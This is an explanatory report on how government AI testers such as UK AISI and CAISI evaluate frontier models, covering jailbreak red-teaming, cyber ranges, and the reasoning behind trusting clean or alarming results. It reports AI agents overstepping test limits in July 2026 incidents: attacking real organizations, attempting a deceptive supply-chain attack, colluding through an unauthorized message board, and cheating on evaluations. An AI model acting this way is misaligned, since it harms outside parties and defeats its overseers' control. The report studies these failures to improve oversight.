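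Evaluators can also run different tests under the same name without realizing it. CAISI had been giving models internet access on SWE-bench Verified while other evaluators had not. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts the others had published. The effect was probably small, since CAISI found that models had looked up the answer in only about 0.1 percent of transcripts.

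Developers can help prevent such differences by explaining how to run their models. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside testers on setting up Codex, its coding agent. The network also recommends a small trial run to check that scores roughly match the developer's, since a service may deliver a model in a degraded form, for instance with a lower limit on how much text it can handle. If the scores differ greatly, the tester should look for the cause, because adjusting the test until they match would mean the result is no longer independent.

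### Signs of weak elicitation in a report

A report that gives a score should also state the prompts, or at least how the testers developed them, as well as the tools and scaffold, the number of attempts, the reasoning setting and the token limit. If all the models had the same prompt and scaffold, the scores may be a fair comparison under those conditions, but they are weak evidence of the most any of the models can do.

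Unexplained low scores are another warning sign. If a new model does worse than its predecessor, or much worse than its developer reported, the test setup may have had a faulty connection or the wrong answer format. Good testers read the transcripts of failed attempts, then report what went wrong and whether the model's safeguards were on.

The report should explain how the testers looked for cheating and scored it. If cheating was common, the report should give the result under more than one way of scoring the cheating, as METR did. It should also say whether the testers tuned their methods on the same tasks they used for the final score.

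The wording of the conclusion matters too. "The model cannot do the task" is a much stronger claim than the test result "The model did not complete the task in ten attempts with these tools", so a report that makes the stronger claim needs to show that the testers tried hard enough to support it.

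## What government testers have found and what they have missed

UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every AI system it has tested, and its hacking tests have detected several jumps in what models can do without human help. But no government evaluator publicly predicted the breaches of July 2026, when AI agents under test, including some in a UK AISI test, attacked real organizations.

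A finding is most valuable when it is new to the developer and leads the developer to change something. Testers and companies often publish findings without saying whether the developer already knew about the problem or what it changed in response, so the value of many findings is hard to judge.

### Safeguard tests

In December 2025 UK AISI summed up two years of testing in its Frontier AI Trends Report. Testers found ways round every system's protections, though some companies' protections were stronger than others', according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. UK AISI measures progress by how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase.

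That month, the red team's leader reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, but getting other harmful content took 10 minutes, which suggests that companies had put most of their effort into the danger they feared most. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

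More capable models were not much safer. In Davies's data, differences in capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Companies therefore have to work on safeguards separately, and governments can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to misuse.

In May 2026 the reported time to break a new OpenAI model's safeguards was roughly six hours, about the same as the best figure from the previous year. Safeguards may still have improved, because attackers improve too, and it takes better safeguards to hold them off for the same time. In February, for example, UK AISI had announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Six hours of expert work would put off a casual user but not a well-funded criminal group.

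Developers know that someone can usually beat their safeguards, but they don't know which attack will work until a tester reports it. A finding can stay useful after the tested model is out of date, since OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Outsiders seldom learn how well a fix worked.

CAISI's best-documented success concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's September 2025 account, CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked, then tested the released version. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Their demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws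 within one business day.

CAISI has few other public results of this kind. Transformer reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list findings from UK AISI and none from CAISI. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra also has separate sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. But system cards are a poor measure of CAISI's work, because some of it is classified and its main audience is the US government. The two institutes have also published together, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 and on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, in July 2026.

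The Astra card also includes tests by private organizations. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology, Irregular tested its hacking ability, Gray Swan tested its resistance to instructions hidden in web pages and files, and Apollo Research tested its tendency to deceive. Private testers can do much of what a government evaluator does, but the company chooses them and usually pays them.

### Hacking tests

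UK AISI's most widely reported results come from its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The table shows the number of attempts in which a model completed the whole attack.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, when first tested | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
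| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Shah (2026) reports the May results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The increase from 3 successes to 6 on The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network, could be luck, since there were only ten attempts each time. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

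Anthropic already knew that Mythos was dangerous and had withheld it from the public for that reason. UK AISI provided an outside check and a comparison that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could easily have made. On expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A minister would want to know that a second company had a model about as good at hacking as the one Anthropic was withholding. However, neither model faced active defences on the test range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

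UK AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps and meant it to be much harder. Unlike UK AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, and UK AISI expected no public model to finish the range in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every attempt. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

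However, the testers had made an error with the network's router, which gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI intended, though the models still had no passwords. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they in effect began as intruders who were already inside the network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the error alone didn't make the range easy. But nobody knows whether the Astra models would have got in from outside, and UK AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

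Other conditions helped the models. Help Net Security reported that the network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to an attack, and that UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences because it worked badly in the simulation. But better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

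OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk three months before these results came out, so the results can't have surprised the company much. It responded by pointing to the stricter safeguards on the public version. British network managers had the most reason to act. The NCSC told them to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

The test was also cheap to run. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and the median attempt cost $168 in tokens, so all 12 attempts would have cost about $2,000 at public prices. The main expense was staff time, since designing the test took five months. More computing power would not have made this finding much stronger, but an extra network engineer might have caught the router error.

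### The breaches of July 2026

Three organizations that test AI models lost control of agents around the same time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations. Its later review, *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, describes four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. In its instructions, the partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. To look for similar cases, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude found no others as serious. Outsiders could not have done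 this search, and they have to trust a Claude model's judgement of what other Claude models did.

UK AISI's case began on 25 July, nine days after Hugging Face's disclosure. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was using seven models to compare two cyber ranges and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations, or otherwise outside the test's intended limits.

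Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind.

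In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they trust. Mythos 5 invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

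UK AISI learned something important and published it along with its own errors, but the test wasn't designed to look for this behaviour, so it is only partly fair for the institute to present the discovery as the kind it exists to make. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped the runs within an hour. Mistakes in some prompts had led the agents to treat the task as having no permitted solution. UK AISI also admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

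The developers' responses partly match this account. OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Anthropic plans to assess the Mythos 5 transcripts itself. UK AISI has since introduced tighter network controls, monitoring during tests and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It also ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

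### What METR's investigation added

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack but did not discover it. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

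The finding about cooperation matters because a tester who runs one agent at a time can't see agents cooperate. In UK AISI's incident, an agent showed a small version of this behaviour when it left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge. OpenAI has since built tests for such cooperation. On problems like those in the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about whether other agents were present in 43 percent of sampled runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in under 4 percent.

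METR's account is also more credible than the company's alone, even though the investigators had limited time on site. No government evaluator appears to have published an investigation of its own. UK AISI has also asked METR to review the institute's own July incident, which suggests that it sees value in outside review.

### Had any government test given warning?

Government testers had published some general warnings that gave readers reason to take containment seriously. In March 2026 UK AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the sealed environments that contain them. UK AISI described it as the first systematic benchmark of its kind. In April UK AISI published work on the conditions under which models act against their users' intentions.

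The institute's study of cheating came closer to what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated in 12.6 percent of its runs, according to The Decoder. A model that breaks a test's rules to get the answer might well attack something outside the test for the same reason. But UK AISI published the study on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, though the companies may have seen the results earlier.

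The most prominent statement before the breaches was a December 2025 Computer Weekly report that no model in UK AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That may well have been true of the models and tests of the time, but many readers would have remembered the reassurance seven months later.

There was no specific public warning of the three breaches, partly because government evaluators mostly test models, and two of the breaches depended on mistakes in how companies or their contractors had set up a test. Even a perfect test of Claude would not have revealed that a contractor had left a test connected to the internet. To find that mistake, an evaluator would have had to inspect the company's own testing, as METR now can at Anthropic.

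A government could have tested for the other part of the problem, a model's willingness to attack targets outside its task, and UK AISI did so in September.

### A test based on the incidents

In a new test, UK AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of a difficult hacking evaluation in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so the agent couldn't reach any real system. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

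Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope far less often when its instructions were clearer. OpenAI's system card, published on 3 September, reports that in the same kind of test it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12 percent figure is well below the 29.2 percent that UK AISI published later that month. It isn't clear how the two figures relate, and they may count different behaviour or come from different sets of runs.

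UK AISI's test ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite order from OpenAI's own tests, which is the best example of a government test disagreeing with the developer's. OpenAI concluded that Astra was the better aligned of the two. In OpenAI's test with a planted target outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra received 34.

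Both results could be right. A model may have learned to leave one kind of target alone without learning the general rule. Skill could also explain some of the difference, since a complete supply-chain attack is hard and GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried and failed more often. Astra had signs that the setting was artificial, and sometimes noticed faults in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the result is much less worrying. UK AISI was still studying this when OpenAI published the card.

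OpenAI published the findings and released the model anyway, with monitoring for misaligned behaviour and the cyber filters that UK AISI had switched off. On 9 September it revised the card to stress that finding no failures in a test doesn't prove that a model is reliable. It didn't give UK AISI's result as the reason, so how the government's test affected OpenAI's decisions is unknown.

UK AISI's tests of how easily people can monitor Astra mostly confirmed OpenAI's findings. When told to control what it wrote in its reasoning, Astra complied in 93 percent of samples, against 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the written reasoning a less trustworthy record. OpenAI's own tests showed the same trend. UK AISI also found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries that outside users depend on were missing in long simulated hacking runs. OpenAI's researchers may have had less reason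 to notice this fault because they can read the full reasoning. UK AISI didn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and described its testing time as limited.

The September test didn't need a huge budget. If GPT-5.6 Sol completes an attack in 6.3 percent of runs, a tester who runs the simulation 35 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one completed attack. UK AISI could have afforded that before July, but it hadn't yet thought of the test, which it based on attacks models had already made. UK AISI accepts that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem. More staff might help, particularly staff who have seen models misbehave inside a company.

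### What the public record leaves out

Published findings make testers look better than they are, because a tester who overlooks a danger has nothing to report, and only an attacker or an accident can later expose the failure. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the summer of 2026, but by late October fewer than ten posts on its blog were mainly about particular models' results. Other findings appear in system cards, where the developer decides what to include, and some never become public.

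UK AISI publishes some negative results. It reported that Astra never sabotaged AI safety research in its unprompted test, and that GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks. Its account of its July incident is also more candid than a purely self-interested organization would have written. But the incident had already reached GitHub users and a project maintainer, so it would have been difficult to keep quiet.

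The companies' record has a different bias. They run far more tests than any government, often with unreleased models, so they have more opportunities for accidents. Dangers that their staff find and fix early rarely make news, while an attack on another company does. Comparing governments' public successes with companies' public accidents would therefore make the government testers look much better than they are.

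A fairer way to measure what testers miss is to plant a problem and see whether they find it. In December 2025, UK AISI published an exercise of this type that compared ten methods of detecting models that underperform on purpose. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI seems to publish a similar score for its routine tests of new models, so the share of serious problems those tests miss is unknown.

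## How far a government test result can be trusted

A government evaluator that is short of staff, tokens and time can give a reliable warning but only weak reassurance. If it shows that a model can do something dangerous, the result stands however small the team was, but if it finds nothing, it may have missed a danger that a more thorough search would have found.

### Why a clean result is weaker than an alarm

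CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is an example of a reliable warning. Its staff built a working attack that OpenAI could check, and the size of CAISI's team did not affect whether the flaws were real. If the same people had spent the same time and found nothing, OpenAI would have learned much less.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies the difference. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that the test never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the ability and 800 don't.

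Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and all 800 harmless ones pass the test. A strong team that catches 90 percent of the dangerous models misses 20, so a model that passes has a 20 in 820 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.4 percent. If a weaker team catches only 50 percent, it misses 100, and the chance rises to 100 in 900, or about 11 percent.

In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before the test and *d* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance after a clean result is

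*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Chance of danger before the test | After a clean test that catches 90% | After a clean test that catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33.3% |

The weaker team raises 100 alarms to the stronger team's 180, but each is just as trustworthy, because by assumption neither team raises false alarms. Its clean results, however, leave more than four times as much risk as the stronger team's. A shortage of resources therefore undermines clean results more than alarms.

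If an institute's testing skill stays the same, its clean results give less reassurance each year, because improving models are more likely to be dangerous before the test. When that chance is 20 percent, a clean result from a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models lowers it to 2.4 percent. The test would have to catch 97.5 percent of them to reach the same figure from a starting chance of 50 percent.

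Real tests do give false alarms. A model may find the answer online instead of working it out, or a badly configured network may let it in, as a router error partly did in UK AISI's Zero Energy range. If 5 percent of the 800 harmless models set off an alarm, there would be 40 false alarms, and the chance that a model flagged by the weaker team was dangerous would fall from 100 percent to 71 percent. But a tester can investigate an alarm by reading the transcript, fixing the fault and running the task again, whereas a missed danger produces no alarm to investigate.

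The 90 and 50 percent figures are invented, but the number of attempts partly indicates the real ones. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 35 percent chance of seeing no success, and one who makes only three has a 73 percent chance. A tester who saw no success could accurately report that the model never completed the attack.

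### Competence and independence

People who argue about whether to trust a test often confuse the tester's competence, which is its ability to find a danger, with its independence, which is its freedom to look for the danger and report what it finds. More money can buy competence, but it does little for independence.

A скilled team's results can become much less reliable if the team loses its independence. Suppose the strong team in the example still catches 180 of the 200 dangerous models, but its superiors suppress half of those findings and let the public believe that the tests were clean. The public then sees 910 apparently clean models, of which 110, or 12 percent, are dangerous. That is slightly worse than the 11 percent left by a team that catches only half of the dangerous models but reports them all.

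Government evaluators depend in three main ways on the companies they test. The first is access. A developer that dislikes a report can be slower to share its next model, and an evaluator who knows this may choose milder words. Outsiders would find such self-restraint almost impossible to detect. There is some evidence against it at UK AISI. On 28 September the institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test in November. But this is only one case, and OpenAI had already published the main result in its own system card.

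A company that supplies too few credits can limit how thoroughly anyone tests its model. Recruitment is a harder problem. Governments want people who have worked at frontier developers because those people know how the models behave, and many will expect to go back. A tester may not want to embarrass a past or future employer. An institute can keep staff off tests of companies they have recently left, but a cyber team of four may have nobody else to run them.

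Hiring from AI companies can also expose an evaluator to political suspicion. Collin Burns's time at Anthropic helped qualify him to lead CAISI, but it also raised doubts about his independence.

The usual reply is that a company judging itself has a much stronger conflict of interest. A government evaluator who writes a harsh report risks an awkward relationship with the developer, whereas a developer that reaches the same conclusion may have to postpone a product. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has an interest in stressing this because it is arguing for standards that would also bind its rivals. Still, the pause surely did hurt its competitive position, and a government tester faces no comparable loss.

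The reply is right that companies have the greater conflict of interest, but their results still have some value. When a developer announces that its own model is dangerous and restricts the product as a result, the announcement is more believable because it usually goes against the developer's commercial interest, although a reputation for dangerous power can also attract customers and investors. A developer's claim that it found no danger needs more checking, because a limited search can miss dangers and the company benefits from finding none.

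Outside firms hired by the developer don't fully solve this, because the developer can limit what they see or stop using them. Under the White House accord, the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

A weak government test can still add a lot to a strong company test if the two miss different dangerous models. Suppose the company's test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, the government's catches 50 percent, and a dangerous model that passes one is no more likely to pass the other. Of the 200 dangerous models, 20 pass the company's test and 10 of those also pass the government's. A model that passes both tests then has a 10 in 810 chance of being dangerous, or 1.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent after the company's test alone. If the government repeats the company's tests with fewer tokens, it will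 probably miss the same 20 models, and the chance will stay at 2.4 percent.

### Political pressure on CAISSI

Governments, like companies, have an interest in test results. A week after President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order (republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI kept testing models.

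The article relied on unnamed sources, who described a struggle over who should control model testing. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order had created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. Others, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could delay new models. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. It may have supported its own tester because it found the tests useful, because it found them comfortable, or simply because it preferred CAISI to the security agencies.

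On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models.

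The halt was only partial. CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and its web page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released two weeks after the executive order. Both reports cover Chinese models. CAISI doesn't seem to have published a comparable report on a new American model since June.

That pattern is a reason for some caution about the reports that did come out. In July the administration was debating whether to restrict Chinese models, so comparisons with American ones were politically useful to it. But the Kimi K3 findings don't all favor the same policy. They help people who want to show that the United States is ahead, because the model trailed the best American systems, but they also help people who want a ban, because its safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI's part in the work also makes a slanted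 result less likely.

The centre's reporting lines have changed too. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to CNA, citing a report by The Information, and the three senior officials due to move to the White House will report to the two men. In November, AP cited two former officials who said the White House arrangement was informal. The centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

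CAISI's tests reportedly had little influence on the year's most important decisions about American models. Transformer attributes the June export controls on Mythos and Fable to a contest among people the president listened to, including cabinet members, advisers and business leaders. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have run their own tests days before Anthropic switched the models off, but the results appear to have made little difference. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay GPT-5.6 and then allow it. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on its findings.

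Some critics told AP that the White House might politicize decisions about dangers such as bioweapons, and that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, added that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The administration also declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite reaching an agreement in September with Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

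The changes can also be read as bringing testers closer to the people who make decisions. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for this. If CAISI's trouble in June was that nobody took its tests into account, putting testers near the president's advisers is a sensible remedy, and it could bring more money. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre would benefit from more resources.

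UK AISI publishes findings that embarrass developers, and occasionally the institute itself, despite its closeness to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it is part of a ministry that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

Both readings of the American changes could be correct. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. There is better evidence that officials have limited what the centre publishes. They gave a temporary reason for halting publication, yet five months later AP still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Security may explain part of the silence, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help a criminal. But the centre could publish results without those details, and UK AISI publishes results from the same kinds of tests.

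Greater influence would also make pressure on CAISI more likely. Officials had little reason to interfere with its tests when the results affected nothing. If a test can decide whether a company keeps a product on sale, the company and its allies will care a great deal about the report. A law giving the centre a permanent role, such as the bill that the House science committee approved in June, would offer it some protection, as would a rule requiring it to publish at least a summary of every completed evaluation.

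For now, a warning from CAISI about an American model would deserve to be taken seriously, particularly if it included enough detail for others to check. The lack of a warning is little evidence of safety, because outsiders can't tell whether the centre found no problems, found a problem and didn't disclose it, or never tested the model.

### Does a weak test do more harm than no test?

One objection to small government testing teams is that they give people a false sense of security. A company can announce that a government has tested its model, a minister can repeat the claim, and the public may mistake a brief check for an official guarantee.

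Bayes' rule shows how overestimating a test's ability to catch dangerous models can do harm. Suppose a company will drop an expensive safeguard if the chance that its model is dangerous is below 5 percent. Without a test, it puts the chance at 20 percent and keeps the safeguard. The model then passes a test that catches half of dangerous models. If the company believes the test catches 90 percent, it will put the chance at 2.4 percent and drop the safeguard. The correct figure is 11 percent, so the company makes a worse decision than it would have made without the test, even though the result was accurate and useful.

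The company misread the result. If it knew that the test caught only half of dangerous models, it would put the chance that this model is dangerous at 11 percent and keep the safeguard. This supports the standard reply that testers can state the limits of their work and let readers judge. A correctly interpreted test never leaves people worse informed, however few resources went into it.

Testers can list the risks they left out, but they can't say what share of dangerous models they would catch, because they haven't measured it. They also can't warn about dangers that nobody has thought of. Before July 2026, a list of untested risks in a hacking evaluation would probably not have included hundreds of agents organizing an attack on a message board.

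Caveats also tend to disappear as people pass on a result. CAISI and UK AISI called their Kimi K3 report preliminary and explained why they had run only some of their tests. The one-line summary on AISI's own blog includes the finding that the model trails the leading American ones, but omits the selective testing and that Kimi K3 once completed a whole network attack. A newspaper article or a minister's speech is likely to leave out more.

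The objection is strongest where a test serves as a certificate. No government evaluator in Britain or the United States certifies models as safe, but "tested by the government" can sound like certification in a company's launch announcement. An evaluator can make that impression less likely by describing its search in the main finding instead of declaring "no serious risk".

The same objection applies to tests by developers, who have more resources but also stronger commercial interests. Closing a small government team would leave people relying on the developers' tests. The case for keeping such a team is therefore good as long as it reports its limits prominently, but weaker if officials use its name while hiding what it did.

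### What a report should disclose

Seven items would let a reader estimate how thorough a test was. The table applies them to the Kimi K3 assessment, a useful example because it is short, involved both institutes, and describes its limits better than many company reports do.

| Item | Why a reader needs it | In the Kimi K3 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company may later change the model | Name and release date (16 July 2026), but no exact version |
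| Access | Safeguards or a poor connection can hide an ability | Safeguards switched off for the closed American models and active on Kimi K3; no details of who hosted it |
| Time | A short search misses more | No staff hours or testing days |
| Compute | A low limit lowers the score | 100 million tokens and ten attempts on the network attack; no token limit for the other test |
| Elicitation | Weak prompts or tools lower the score | No description of the prompts, tools or reasoning setting |
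| Developer edits | A company may have removed or softened findings | No statement on whether any company saw a draft |
| Untested risks | Readers may assume the test covered everything | States that the cyber tests were selective and lists ways the network was unrealistic |

Besides the network attack, the institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. They would normally have run more tests, but couldn't because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. CAISI notes that its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

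The positive findings need little further support. Kimi K3 completed the network attack once, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. More staff or tokens could have shown that it succeeds more often, but not that it is incapable of the attack. However, the test network had a deliberately built route to the goal, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so CAISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already has a way in.

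The negative findings depend much more on the missing items. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. If the 41 flaws are typical, a model with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent could still have failed them all by chance. That range doesn't account for a token limit that was too low or tools that suited the American models better, and readers can't judge either from the published account.

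On the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. The gap is large, and changing the tools tends not to change how models rank, so Kimi K3 probably was behind. How far behind is less certain, because CAISI and UK AISI don't report whether it was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, which earlier UK AISI research suggests can matter a good deal. They also had only a week to test the model between its release and publishing their results, unless they had access in advance.

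Testers could fill most of the gaps in the table with one sentence each. They have good reasons to keep some details private, since publishing exact prompts could spoil a test or help an attacker, but they could still give the number of staff days and describe the tools in general terms. They could also state whether any company saw the draft and whether it asked for changes. METR does something similar when it discloses that Anthropic has redacted METR's findings.

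Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and AISI intended to test the model again once they were public. Anyone with suitable computers could then repeat the test with more tokens or better tools. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, outsiders need the developer's agreement to repeat a test that requires the safeguards to be switched off, so they depend more heavily on what the original testers disclose.

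## Whether governments should match the companies or build targeted capacity

None of the main plans for enlarging CAISI would let the US government match one large developer. The plans cost between $20 million and $155 million a year, while repeating all of Anthropic's safety testing might cost about $270 million. In practice, the government has to choose how large a targeted body should be and how much work to leave to companies and private testers.

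### What matching would require

To match a developer, a government would need enough staff, computing power, access and skill to repeat all of the developer's safety testing. Companies don't publish what they spend on this testing, so any cost estimate depends on guesses. Suppose Anthropic has 265 safety staff, or 5 percent of its employees, and uses 1 percent of its computing for safety tests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a government technical expert at about $350,000 a year, so 265 of them would cost $93 million. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, 1 percent of its computing would add $179 million.

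Matching five companies of that size would cost about $1.4 billion a year, although a government could save some money by using the same tests on several companies' models. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of its total budget as Britain does. IFP offers this figure only as a comparison, and its own plan costs $84 million.

Money alone would not be enough, because the developer would still have to share early checkpoints, internal models and, for some tests, the weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites researchers who think no existing data centre could stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. The memo therefore proposes a new facility, cut off from outside networks. This facility accounts for much of the plan's difficulty and delay.

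### Arguments for targeted capacity

An evaluator can be much smaller than the developer it evaluates. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a computing cluster for verifying and evaluating frontier models would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. IFP reasons similarly, assigning few staff positions to tests of general ability because companies already do these well.

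The comparison of chips is weak evidence, since testing a model takes less computing than training it, whoever does the testing. Sampling is a better reason to think that a government can check a developer's tests with fewer resources. If 10 of a developer's 100 tests are faulty and a government repeats 10 chosen at random, it has about a two-thirds chance of repeating at least one faulty test. This works only if the developer hands over complete records of all 100, and a sample can't expose a danger that the developer never tested for. UK AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra ranked two models in the opposite order from OpenAI's tests, which nobody could have learned by rereading OpenAI's results.

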